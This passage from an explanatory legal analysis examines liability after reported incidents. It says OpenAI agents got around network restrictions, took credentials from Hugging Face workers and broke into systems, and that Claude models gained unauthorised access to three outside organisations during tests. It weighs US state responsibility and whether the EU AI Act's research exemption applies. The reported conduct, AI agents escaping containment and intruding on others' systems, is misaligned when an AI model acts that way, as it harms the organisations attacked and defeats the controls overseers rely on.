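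Outsiders can't yet check much of this. By agreement, the METR and Redwood assessment did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The researchers took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. A court would want to hear from the employees who saw the early signs and find out whom they told.

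### The United States

The case against the United States is the weakest. Nothing published suggests that a government agency ordered, directed or later adopted the attack, so the agents' conduct doesn't count as the state's own. An accuser would have to argue that the government failed in a duty to prevent the attack, and would need evidence that officials knew, or should have known, of the danger in time to act.

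Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. But Hugging Face had cut off the agents on 13 July, so the FBI probably heard too late for the government to stop anything. It would matter much more if officials had heard about the events of May and June. SB 53 requires OpenAI to send risk summaries to California. If one of those had mentioned agents getting around their network restrictions, an accuser could argue that the United States knew, since California's officials count as officials of the United States.

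It is unclear who would bring the claim. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the country accused of failing to prevent the intrusion is also home to the main victim. Another government would need to show its own injury, for example by proving that the agents broke into servers on its territory. Agents took credentials from Hugging Face workers in four cloud regions, but the published accounts don't include the regions' locations.

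The government's best defence is that it didn't know. If it had known, it could have acted, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had shown a month earlier.

### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission's AI Office is the only regulator known to be pursuing the matter. In October, it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews story cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reports that the office asked both companies for more information about incidents in which their models had gone online and broken into other organisations' systems.

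Anthropic's disclosure that summer concerned the cybersecurity tests described earlier, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Although Yicai describes both companies' models as breaking out of their test environments, only OpenAI's agents had to defeat controls that kept them off the internet. Anthropic's tests were already online because of the misconfiguration. A charge against Anthropic would therefore concern how it and its testing partner set up the tests, as well as what Claude did once online.

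The AI Act's list of prohibited practices doesn't include hacking. The Commission would instead have to show that the companies broke their duties as providers of general-purpose models, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Fines for breaking these duties can reach 3% of annual turnover.

Constantin reported that some lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Its text gives them a good argument. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is released, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. OpenAI's prototype seems to fit both provisions, since only a small number of staff used it and the company never intended to sell it.

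The exemption also has a sensible purpose. Developers should be able to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and they might test less if every experiment were subject to the whole law.

**The argument that it does apply.** The Commission could make this argument most easily about Sol. If OpenAI had already released Sol when the tests began, they were not pre-release tests, at least for that model. A similar argument would cover any Claude model that was on sale when Anthropic tested it.

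The Act also requires providers of the riskiest models to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The mention of development would have little effect if nothing before release could count. OpenAI could reply that the duty applies only to providers, and that a company becomes the provider of a particular model by putting it on the market. The Commission might then ask whether the prototype had helped train a model that OpenAI did release, which Wijk and colleagues did not examine.

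The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape fits the Act's definition of such testing poorly, even if it reaches real servers like Hugging Face's. The Act defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. On a literal reading, a company would lose the exemption if it deliberately tested its agents on real servers but keep it if it carelessly let them out. A court might be reluctant to accept that result, though amending the Act would be a cleaner solution.

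OpenAI could also object to a fine for what it did in July. The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine them only on 2 August 2026. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining any failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate incident report.

Together, these arguments give the Commission a plausible case over Sol, but a case over the prototype, which did most of the damage, would be much harder to make.

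On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that both companies were likely to face formal investigations, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). Two days later, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the investigations could open as early as that month. The Commission was then still assessing the companies' replies and had not publicly decided whether the exemption protects them.
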